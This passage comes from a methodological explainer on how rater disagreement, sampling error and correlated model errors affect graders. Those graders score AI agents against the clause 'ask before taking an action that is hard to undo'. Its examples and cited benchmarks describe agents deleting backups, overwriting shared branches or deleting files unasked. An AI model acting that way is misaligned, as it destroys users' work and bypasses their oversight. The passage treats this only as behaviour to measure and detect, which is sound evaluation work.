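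Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, because longer texts take more effort to read and tired raters give more scattered answers. Their measure of multiple humps in the ratings, which random carelessness should affect less, rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. More context therefore didn't reduce the splits, though fatigue may explain the extra spread with paragraphs. A longer description of an agent's action may likewise not reduce disagreement among raters. The experiment is weaker evidence about context that answers a specific question, such as whether a second copy of a file exists.

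A split that reappears with new raters is not due to chance, but it can still come from a common mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes inference items on which people disagreed because some had difficulty imagining a different scenario. Typically only one label was correct.

### Raters who review their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had raters look for their own errors. The 500 items came from those that Nie and colleagues had relabelled, and all 500 had divided the original raters. Four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label. They saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names.

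| Labels counted | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All labels from the first round | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose own author still accepted the explanation | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels whose explanation at least two of the other three accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels (about 15%) were errors. Review removed part of the disagreement, but many items kept more than one label. The rise in alpha overstates how much the annotators converged, because dropping the labels that other people reject raises agreement automatically.

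The definition of error is also open to dispute. In one example, annotators compared a text saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction. The label counts as an error because the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it, even though two of the other three annotators accepted that explanation. Under the same rule, a mistake doesn't count as an error if the annotator who made it never notices it.

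Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to ask whether raters imperfectly measure one shared truth, as Dawid and Skene's method assumes, or each apply their own. They estimated how much the acceptance of an explanation depended on the item, the explanation's writer, its judge, and the pairing of the two. If the item matters most, some items are hard for everyone, whereas if judges and pairings matter most, people differ in stable ways.

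The variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the figures look more like a mixture. Items mattered almost as much as judges, and a judge who accepts more explanations than most may be lenient. The variance for pairings is the best evidence that some people share a reading. However, the 16 pairings include the four in which annotators judged their own work, and if they preferred their own explanations, that would also increase the variance. Chew and colleagues warn that people may agree because they use the same shortcut, or disagree because only some of them have the necessary expertise.

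### What re-rating and discussion can show

Asking the same raters again can show whether they disagree firmly or are undecided, which a larger panel can't. The flag share of 0.6 for the shared branch could come from either. Raters with firm views will repeat their verdicts a month later. If every rater is undecided and flags the action with probability 0.6, a rater will give the same verdict twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

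In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), ratings of the same images by the same person five months apart had a rank correlation of 0.788, while ratings by different people correlated at 0.673. Two people with identical views would be expected to reach only about 0.79, so people's own inconsistency accounted for roughly two thirds of the gap between 0.673 and perfect agreement.

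Differences between raters aren't always stable either. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. In the first round, no two annotators' scores had a correlation stronger than 0.24. In the second, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.678, more strongly than either's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. A grader trained on the first-round scores would have learned a disagreement that these two annotators largely no longer had.

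Re-rating doesn't expose a firmly held misconception, because a rater who wrongly thinks the branch is recoverable will give the same answer every month. Telling the rater that it isn't, then asking again, is a better test. The table shows how a rater who let the agent overwrite the branch might respond to different follow-ups.

| Why the rater didn't flag the action | Asked again a month later | Told that no other copy exists | Given a definition of "hard to undo" |
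| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip of attention | Usually corrects it | Not needed | Not needed |
| Wrong belief about the facts | Repeats the verdict | Changes it | Repeats it |
| Different reading of the words | Repeats the verdict | Repeats it | Changes it if the definition says otherwise |
| Both verdicts seemed reasonable | Often changes it | May settle on one | May settle on one |

Discussion among raters can reveal missing facts and words that people read differently. It can also produce agreement for bad reasons, such as deference to a confident colleague. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that the success of discussion can depend on training participants to argue effectively, communicating inclusively and grouping compatible people. An evaluator should therefore collect private verdicts and reasons before and after a discussion. A rater who changes a verdict after learning that no other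 copy exists has corrected an error, but a change made only because everyone else changed theirs is not evidence about the clause.

The reasons can also point to a fault in the labels. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled the same 32 runs of software agents. The researchers then examined 110 labels on which the reviewers differed, and changed 17 of the primary labels. Many disagreements were about the difference between "not observed" and "unknown", and clearer definitions might have prevented them.

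### Whose judgments count

The disagreement that remains after correcting errors depends on who the raters are. Plank (2022) called it "human label variation", where people give different labels for valid reasons. Cabitza, Basile and colleagues developed perspectivism, the view that developers should keep each rater's label on subjective tasks instead of merging the labels into one. One argument for it is that merging favours the largest group of raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, who are mostly younger.

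Averaging can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half of a large population are programmers who share repositories with a team, and 90% of them flag the overwriting of the branch. The other half work alone, and 30% of them flag it. The pooled flag share is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A grader that outputs 0.6 matches the pool exactly but is off by 0.3 for each group.

The pooled share also depends on whom the evaluator recruits. If only 20% of the raters worked in teams, the share would be 0.42, and an agent with a cutoff of 0.5 would overwrite the branch without asking. The decision flips when fewer than a third of the raters work in teams, even though no one's judgment has changed.

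Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes this choice explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, for example nine team programmers and three people who work alone. The system fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their labels and combines them. In the example, this jury's expected flag share would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

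One objection is that a developer could choose whichever panel gives the preferred answer. Supporters can reply that every panel has a composition, and that recruiting whoever is available only hides it. This is a good reason to publish the composition, but it doesn't settle what the composition should be. For an agent that works in one company's repository, the colleagues whose work it might destroy have the strongest claim to be included. The choice is much harder for a rule that applies to millions of users. Collecting more labels can't settle it, but the developer can use labels to test whether the choice matters, by checking whether group differences reappear in new samples and are large enough to move a score across the cutoff.

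Choosing jurors by group also assumes that group membership predicts their verdicts. Omar and colleagues ran replacement tests by group on DICES, a chatbot safety dataset built for studying differences between groups. Even in this dataset, human alpha was below 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, which means that people within those groups disagreed at least 80% as much as chance would predict. Knowing a juror's age or race would therefore often reveal little about their verdict.

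People may also see the same things and differ in what they care about. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared pairs of chatbot answers, including 21 on which model graders disagreed. On those 21, two people agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time. When asked which answer had more of a particular quality, such as specificity, they agreed 92.8% of the time. These cases were few and hand-picked, and the pattern may not hold for every quality. When two model graders preferred different answers, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%.

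An evaluator could use the same approach for the clause by asking raters whether the original can be recovered, how long recovery would take, and whether the action breaks the clause. If raters agree on the first two questions but split on the third, they disagree about how to apply the clause rather than about the facts. A grader could then keep its own factual answers and learn how much weight a chosen population gives each one. Cao and colleagues tested this kind of reweighting on 21 graders, and average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

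### Predicting individual evaluators

A grader could also be designed to predict each person's judgments separately. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose one reply or "neutral". Afterwards they watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. To predict a person's verdict on a new pair, the grader was given one to eight of that person's earlier judgments, sometimes with the explanations or a record of clicks and reading times. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and four numbers of examples.

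| What the grader saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Earlier verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Earlier verdicts and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Earlier verdicts, clicks and reading times | 45.7% | 49.2% |

Examples from a different person helped far less, so the grader learned something about the individual. But it did no better than a rule that always predicts the person's most common verdict. On the 20% to 23% of pairs where someone disagreed with the consensus, the grader gave the right label about 36% of the time. Always predicting the consensus would get all of these pairs wrong, but choosing randomly among the three labels would be right 33% of the time.

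The most consistent trait across the two tasks was how often a person chose "neutral", with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten people who did both. Like leniency in the *VariErr NLI* data, this may reflect a person's answering habits more than how they interpret the standard. The study gives developers little reason to expect a grader to identify why one person in ten dissents, though it tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may do better.

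### What the author meant and what readers understand

An evaluator can also ask a clause's author what the clause covers. One argument for using the author's ruling as the target is that the clause instructs an agent for whose actions the developer is responsible. If the developer wrote it to stop agents from destroying colleagues' work, overwriting the shared branch breaks it, whether six raters in ten see this or only two. Otherwise, a common misreading could change the developer's policy. Another argument is that the author can rule on technical cases that most readers don't understand.

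But the author may never have thought about the disputed case. If nobody considered archived emails when writing the clause, a ruling on them would create a new rule instead of reporting an old intention. A specification may also have several authors who meant different things. He and colleagues point out, in work on statutory construction, that vague drafting helps legislators agree because each can read a preferred meaning into the text. Legislative records help courts work out what a law was for, but written principles for training models usually come without such records.

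An evaluator can test whether the clause's authors have an intention that a grader could match. Each author would rule on the disputed actions separately, and again a month later without seeing the earlier answers. If the authors disagree with each other as much as the raters do, they have not yet settled what the clause means.

The case for readers is that people use a published clause to know what to expect. Users rely on its words when they decide what to delegate to an agent, and outside auditors have only the words to check against. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement, and a meaning known only to the author would do neither. Surveys can show how people understand a text. For *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked people whether various things counted as a "vehicle", and did the same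 for other ordinary words. Neither dictionaries nor data on common usage reliably matched their answers. A developer who wants to know how people understand "hard to undo" should therefore ask them.

Supporters of the author can reply that competent readers don't agree either. Judges who work from the same statutes and precedents give different weight to text, purpose, precedent and moral principle. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, using 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the Court and a dissent gave opposite answers to the same question. Ten models given only the facts and the question gave the Court's answer 91% of the time, possibly because they had learned the outcomes in training.

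The models then received a profile of a judge's legal philosophy, without the judge's name. Their accuracy rose from 9% to 41% for dissenting judges and fell from 91% to 83% for judges on the Court's side. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 62%. A reader's general approach to legal texts therefore helps predict a particular verdict. If so, choosing readers over the author doesn't produce a single answer, and the evaluator again has to decide whose reading counts.

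### When the clause needs rewriting

The wording of the clause may cause a wide split among raters. If raters know the facts, give the same verdicts when asked again, and define "hard to undo" in incompatible ways, the developer should consider rewriting the clause before training a grader to reproduce the split.

He and colleagues measured how often model graders disagree about such rules. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five other models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85% of the conversations.

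They also gave the models 12 different instructions for reading the five most disputed rules. Two matched the main schools of legal interpretation: textualism, which keeps closely to the words, and purposivism, which looks to the aim of the rule. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no instruction. But a developer who adds an instruction is choosing a reading, and greater agreement doesn't show that that reading is right.

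In a second experiment, He and colleagues used a model to rewrite five rules so that simulated readers would agree. A single model simulated the readers by following each of the 12 instructions in turn. Their disagreement, measured by entropy (0 if all agree, 1 if they split evenly), started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell below 0.10 for every rule.

One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and other cruelty. The rewritten rule only requires that they not "promote or condone" it. This probably made agreement easier, because a strict reader of the original could fail a response on an unrelated topic for not opposing torture. But a neutral discussion of torture could now comply. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that a quick human check can miss a change like this.

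He et al. acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. For example, raters would agree with one another under either of the earlier definitions of "hard to undo", but the two definitions would lead them to opposite verdicts on the archived emails. The rule's author therefore has to approve the verdicts as well as the new wording. New raters who see only the published text should then judge the same actions. If they reach the verdicts the author approved, a single gold label can represent both what the author meant and what readers understand.

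Sometimes a developer has good reason to leave a clause open, just as lawmakers sometimes choose broad standards because rigid rules adapt poorly to unforeseen cases. An hour of lost work may be trivial in one job and disastrous in another, so a fixed limit could make agents behave worse even if raters applied it perfectly. The developer can then keep the wording and use the split among informed raters as the grader's target, provided those raters represent the people whose judgments the developer has decided to follow.

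## How many raters are needed, and how many a grader is worth

A split among informed raters can serve as a grader's target only if the evaluator can measure it. So far we have treated the ten raters' flag shares as exact, but ten other people would probably have produced slightly different ones. Many datasets have fewer labels than that. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators typically collect only three to five labels per item and use the most common one. It is reasonable to doubt that so few labels show how a population divides.

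### Sampling error in the flag share

When a share p of the population would flag an action, a single rating has the variance given earlier, p × (1 − p). Averaging m independent ratings divides that variance by m:

expected squared error of the measured flag share = p × (1 − p) / m

Suppose 60% of a large population would flag the overwriting of the shared branch. The share of raters flagging it would typically differ from that figure by 28 percentage points in a panel of three, 15 in a panel of ten and 5 in a panel of 100. Halving the typical error takes four times as many raters.

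This error also enters the grader's score, because the evaluator can compare the grader only with the measured share. On average, the measured squared error is the grader's true squared error plus p × (1 − p) / m. The second term is called the noise floor. Even a grader that predicted the population shares exactly would have this much measured squared error on average.

An evaluator can estimate the floor from the same ratings by dividing the average of p × (1 − p) by m − 1. Using m − 1 instead of m corrects for small panels understating disagreement on average. In the example, p × (1 − p) averages 0.122 over the five actions, so the floor with ten raters is 0.122 / 9, or about 0.0136.

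Grader B's measured squared error is 0.008, which is below the floor, so these ratings can't distinguish B from a perfect grader. Its score of 0.9 for deleting the backup could be correct even though all ten raters flagged that action, because if 90% of the population would flag it, a panel of ten would still be unanimous 35% of the time. Grader A's error of 0.058 is well above the floor. Its score of 1 for the client email also can't be the true share, because two raters didn't flag the email.

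### Removing the noise from a grader's score

The simplest correction is to subtract the floor. The estimated true error is then 0.044 for A, 0.113 for C and −0.006 for B. A true squared error can't be negative, but an estimate that is right on average will sometimes fall below zero when the true error is close to zero. The evaluator should report the negative figure with its margin of error and not treat it as proof that B is perfect.

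More actions would narrow the margin. Suppose B's true error is 0.008 and the five kinds of action are equally common. With ten independent raters per action, an error of that size would be two standard errors above zero with about 50 actions.

Evaluators can also score graders against individual ratings, for example with the Brier score, because disagreement among people then cancels out on average when comparing two graders. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring a grader against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Scores against a majority vote depend on the size of the panel. For example, a grader that flags the shared branch agrees with 60% of individuals but with 65% of majority votes by panels of three.

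Resnick and colleagues' advice applies when an item has no objective answer, or when an error on an obvious item is worse than an error on a borderline one. If there is an objective answer and all errors are equally harmful, they tell evaluators to find that answer, because no panel size guarantees the correct ranking of two graders. For example, a developer who wants to know whether an agent's deletion is reversible should try to restore the file before asking raters.

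### More actions or more raters per action

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between rating many actions once and rating a few actions many times. The table shows the standard errors for 500 ratings in the running example, assuming the five kinds of action come up at random and each action gets a fresh set of raters.

| Actions × raters | Error in the gap between A and B | Error in B's own squared error |
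| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 × 1 | 0.012 | No estimate possible |
| 250 × 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 50 × 10 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 10 × 50 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

One rating per action is best for comparing the two graders. If they output a and b, and the measured flag share is s, the gap between their squared errors is:

(a − s)² − (b − s)² = a² − b² − 2 × s × (a − b)

The s² terms cancel, so noise in s makes the gap less precise but doesn't bias it. Rating a new action also shows how the graders behave in another case, which a second rating of an old action doesn't. B's squared error still contains s², so estimating that error takes at least two ratings per action.

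This assumes that only ratings cost money. If producing a new action costs as much as one rating, the best design for comparing A and B has about four raters per action. If it costs as much as ten ratings, the best number is about 13.

Research on ranking systems also supports rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley and colleagues compared studies that rated each document once with studies that rated half as many documents twice. The single-rated studies consistently gave more stable rankings. The data included only three ratings per item, so the result doesn't cover large panels.

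Dorner and Hardt studied the same choice in *Don't Label Twice*. Li, Yu and Li (2026) summarise the result in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*: under certain assumptions, an evaluator with a large enough budget can compare two yes/no classifiers better by labelling new items than by relabelling old ones. A simple calculation shows why. If each action has a correct label and each rater finds it 80% of the time, scoring against single labels shrinks the expected difference between two graders' accuracies to 60% of its true size. A majority of three raters is right 90% of the time and preserves 79% of the difference, but the same number of labels then covers a third as many actions, which makes the random error 1.7 times as large. If the two graders are close in accuracy, the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 30% higher with single labels than with majorities of three.

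*Forest vs Tree* reaches a different conclusion for measures that compare whole distributions. Pandita and colleagues simulated items whose label distributions resembled those in five real datasets. One simulated model drew its answers from the human distribution for each item, and a worse model drew from a distorted version. They looked for the smallest budget that let them distinguish the two models at the 5% significance level. The table gives that budget and the number of raters per item that worked best within it.

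| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

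Accuracy here means agreement between a model's most common answer and the raters' most common answer. With many answers per item, the worse model's most common answer is usually right too, so the difference between the models shrinks. In a simulation based on the toxic comments with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, but in only 41% of runs with 100 raters per item.

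Total variation behaves differently because it uses the absolute size of each gap, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the true flag share is 0.6, a perfect grader would appear off by an average of 0.29 with two raters, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with 100. A small real difference between two graders is therefore hard to detect without a large panel. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues likewise found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible than collecting fewer per item at the same total cost.

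Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding raters is often more effective than adding items, but their results limit that advice. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and the best design for the last dataset in the table covers a single tweet. That can work in a simulation where every tweet has nearly the same distribution of answers, but one action is too few to judge a grader on. When they measured reliability by the width of confidence intervals, total variation did best with one to eight raters per item. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the raters did, so some of the benefit of adding raters came from sampling the models more often. The researchers did not check the recommended designs against newly collected human data.

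All of these calculations are too optimistic when the same people rate many actions. Suppose a panel of ten includes, by chance, too many people who read "hard to undo" narrowly. The panel will underestimate the flag share on every disputed action, and adding actions won't correct this. In the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for such habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on toxic comments, and evaluators needed larger budgets overall.

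Three labels per item are too few to measure how far a grader is from the shares of human raters who chose each label for a particular action. But a developer who only wants to pick the better of two graders doesn't need to know those shares precisely. A reasonable plan is to collect one rating each on most actions, from many different people, and ten or more each on a random subset to estimate the floor.

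### Expressing a grader's error as a number of raters

Sampling error also provides a natural unit. A panel of m raters estimates the flag share with an average squared error of J / m, where J is the average of p × (1 − p) over all actions. Setting this equal to the grader's squared error gives the size of the panel that would do equally well:

rater-equivalent size = J / grader's squared error

If we treat the flag shares in the example as exact again, J is 0.122. Grader A is worth 0.122 / 0.058, or 2.1 raters. B is worth about 15, and C just under one. A developer who used B's outputs would know the flag shares about as well as one who asked 15 people about every action. But we could not have established B's figure with ten raters per action, because B's error is too small to detect with that many.

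C's value seems high for a grader that gives every action the same score, because the formula compares C with a rater whose single vote is used as the estimate. One flag therefore becomes an estimated share of 1.0. Anyone who knew that 54% of all labels are flags would make a more cautious estimate from one vote.

Resnick and colleagues build this caution into their method, which they first called survey equivalence and now call rater equivalence:

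1. Hold out one rater's label on each item.
2. Draw k of the other raters and turn their votes into a forecast of the held-out label.
3. Score the forecasts, and repeat with many different splits of the raters.
4. Do this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and plot the average score against k. This is the power curve.
5. Score the grader against the held-out labels as well, and find the k at which the curve reaches the grader's score.

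The result can be a fraction. A value of 1.96 means the grader does as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of items and one on the rest.

The second step uses a method called the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner. It finds other items with the same votes, and its forecast is the share of those items that the next rater flagged. If the next rater flagged 90% of the items with two flags and one non-flag, the forecast is 0.9. With no votes, the forecast is the average flag share.

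Applying the same idea to the example, with squared error as the score, lowers all three values.

| Grader | Value when the panel's votes are averaged | Value when the panel's votes are used as well as possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 15 | About 11 |
| C | Just under 1 | 0 |

C is now worth zero raters, because it provides only the average flag share, which the forecast made without any raters already uses. Combining the raters' votes crudely makes the panel's forecast less accurate, so a grader seems to be worth more raters. Resnick and colleagues found this effect in data from a game in which people chose between two images from Reddit. Reddit's own vote totals predicted a player's choice as well as 2.4 raters did, but they seemed to be worth 11.4 raters when the panel's forecast was just the raw share of its votes.

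Calibrating a grader first can also greatly change how many raters it is worth. For a Jigsaw model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the rater equivalence was 4.2 with its original scores and 7.6 after calibration. The confidence intervals are wide because the power curve is nearly flat in that region, so a small change in score changes the rater equivalence by several raters. A classifier of news credibility was worth only 0.48 raters. Its four output levels corresponded to shares of people between 78% and 83%, so it hardly improved on the overall average of 80%.

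### Why 32 graders are worth fewer than four raters

Li, Yu and Li tested whether a panel of graders is worth many more raters than the one or two that a single grader may be worth. They used 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and 1,000 items from each of three tasks in ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues' collection of items with 100 human labels each. Two of the tasks come from SNLI and MNLI. The third, αNLI, asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. Each model gave one label per item, and the researchers compared the proportions of the models' labels with those of the human labels.

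| Task | Raters matched by 32 models | Estimated limit for an unlimited panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SNLI | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| αNLI | 3.4 | 3.7 |

These values use the simple formula above. Sampling noise in the human labels can't explain the low values, because with 100 labels per item the noise floor is only 2% to 4% of the panel's error on MNLI and αNLI. The limits assume that additional models would resemble the current ones. In a smaller check on toxic comments, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 raters.

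The panel's value stops rising because the models make the same errors. If w is the average squared error of a single grader and c is the average product of two graders' errors, the panel's squared error is:

c + (w − c) / k

The error that panel members share, c, is zero for independent raters drawn from the target population, so their error keeps falling as the panel grows. The models' error can't fall below c, however many are added. The published MNLI figures imply that w is about 0.43 and c about 0.19. One average model is then worth about 1.0 raters, and the other 31 together add only 1.3 more.

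Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem by counting errors against the majority human label. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of the same three tasks. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors into a number of independent votes:

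effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 provide 2.18 effective votes, and adding similar models could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel had 2.35 effective votes on SNLI and 2.48 on αNLI.

Choosing models from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 across developers and about 0.44 within the same one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more alike. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as the best single model on MNLI (72.0% versus 71.8%) and less accurate on SNLI (77.7% versus 84.2%), but a developer would need human labels to know which model was best.

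Nine people would also count as fewer than nine effective votes, so two out of nine is less bad than it sounds. When Kohli drew ten simulated raters from the human label distributions, they counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Even raters who vote independently depart from the majority on the same items, the ones that divide people. By this formula, ten raters drawn independently from the flag shares in our example would count as 3.9 votes. If the target is the flag share, the same ten raters count as ten by definition.

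Li, Yu and Li scored their panels in three ways, and the results show how much the choice of target matters. When they counted errors against a single gold label, the 32 models had 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Comparing label proportions gave the 2.3 to 3.8 raters in the table. Measuring how varied the models' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. A panel can have varied errors and still be far from the human label proportions, so the highest figure doesn't mean the panel can replace four to six people in estimating those proportions.

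The values are also low partly because each model had to give one label, and a model that always gives the majority label can't show that a minority disagrees. In our example, 32 copies of grader A would match the majority on every action, but together they would be worth only 2.1 raters. A single grader like B, which outputs a probability, is worth far more. The ChaosNLI results therefore don't show how well the same models would estimate the share of people who would choose each label.

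A developer who does use a panel should consider how similar the models' errors are, as well as how accurate each model is. Li, Yu and Li started with the five most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models whose errors were less similar. On MNLI, this raised the panel's value from 2.1 to 2.5 raters, slightly more than the value of all 32 models together. The replacements were individually less accurate, but the panel's majority vote became more accurate. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

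## Whether results from text labelling hold for graders of agent behaviour

The evidence on panels of graders comes from short texts, as does most of the evidence on label distributions, calibration and response sets. A developer grading an agent against the clause "ask before taking an action that is hard to undo" needs to know how much of this evidence still applies.

Some results hold for any yes/no label because they follow from arithmetic. Grader C is perfectly calibrated but useless whether it is scoring tweets or an agent's decision to delete files, and forced choices can't be used to tell how many people would have accepted both answers. Other results are measurements that could come out differently for agents. For example, models might share more or fewer errors when reading a log of commands than when reading a pair of sentences.

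### Steps, episodes and missing facts

An inference item is two sentences long, but an agent can take hundreds of steps on one task. The evaluator has to decide whether people judge each step or the whole episode (everything the agent did on the task), because verdicts on the steps don't determine the verdict on the episode.

Suppose that in one episode an agent emails the client, overwrites the shared branch, archives the 200 emails and renames the draft, and that the episode breaks the clause if any of these actions does. If the ten raters hold the four readings of "hard to undo" described earlier, everyone who flags any of the actions also flags the email, so 80% flag the episode. If the raters' verdicts on the four actions were independent, the share would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.0, or 94%. A grader could therefore predict the flag share of every action exactly and still get the episode's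 share wrong. If the agent also deleted the backup, all ten raters would flag the episode, and the data would not show their disagreement about the other actions.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of permitted steps would flag 64% of clean 50-step episodes if its errors were independent.

People may also find it harder to judge how an agent worked than whether it succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with human labels in three settings. Kappa was consistently lower for the agent's process than for the outcome. The paper attributes this to process being more subjective, which is plausible, but the grader could also be worse at judging process. A clause about asking before acting concerns process, so good agreement on task success is weak evidence that a grader can apply it.

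*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) provides some evidence that people apply different standards to agents' work. When annotators saw the same question twice, they gave the same rating 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Agreement between annotators was similar for completeness (Fleiss' kappa of 0.63) but much lower for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence (0.12 to 0.27). Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, as it did in text labelling.

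Raters of agents also have to work out what happened. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether web agents had completed their tasks and whether they had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. The experts saw every screenshot and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough. The study's own graders received the record of the agent's behaviour and, at most, the final page. When people and graders have different evidence, they can disagree about the facts even if they interpret the clause the same way.

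Software can settle some of these facts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for 11 kinds of unwanted behaviour. A program detects seven of them, such as deleting files without being asked, by analysing the code or comparing files before and after the run. A grader reads the logs to detect the other four, such as unnecessary changes to the computing environment. In our example, a program could check whether a second copy of the backup exists, and the raters would only have to judge whether the clause covers the deletion.

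Carefully reviewing an agent's work can take a long time. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared 40 pairs of evaluation plans and code, using the agents' source code and execution records. They took 68 minutes per case on average. At that speed, ten ratings on each of 100 cases would take more than 1,100 hours. Judging a single action should take much less time, but the time needed for careful review helps explain why most studies of agents use very few raters.

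### How researchers have validated these graders

Researchers have used language models to grade agent safety since at least ToolEmu (2023). Two newer studies compare such graders with people in some detail. In *AgentAuditor* (2025), Luo, Dai and colleagues built ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 agent records that experts labelled safe or unsafe. *LPS-Bench* (2026) checked its grader on 216 records of agents that operate computers.

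Others grade chat responses against written specifications. Ahmed and colleagues did this in the *SpecEval* audit described earlier. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) collected 24,720 human judgments on 1,200 responses, with about 20 clauses for each response.

| Study | Raters per item | People with each other | Grader with people | What the grader had to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
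| Lù and colleagues | 1, with a second on some records | 89.3% on task success | At best, 69.8% of "success" verdicts correct | One expert's label |
| Luo and colleagues | 5 in a separate check | Average accuracy of 94.0% on safety records | 90.9% accuracy on safety records | Gold label |
| *LPS-Bench* | 2 | 97.2% | 96.2% | Label that both raters gave |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 3 | Kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 | Average kappas of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.00 | Each rater's labels |
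| *Reasoning over Boundaries* | 1 | No overlap between raters | Kappa of 0.86 | One expert's label |

Only Ahmed and colleagues compared the grader with each rater separately. The others scored it against a single label per item.

The *LPS-Bench* figures for the grader and the raters are almost identical, but the grader had an easier test because the study scored it only on records where the two raters agreed. The raters disagreed on six of the 216 records, and the grader matched 202 of the other 210. It could have matched at most one rater on each disputed record, so its average agreement with a rater over all 216 was between 93.5% and 94.9%, compared with 97.2% between the raters. That is still very good, but the raters applied safety criteria written for each case, which probably left less room for interpretation than a general clause about hard-to-undo actions.

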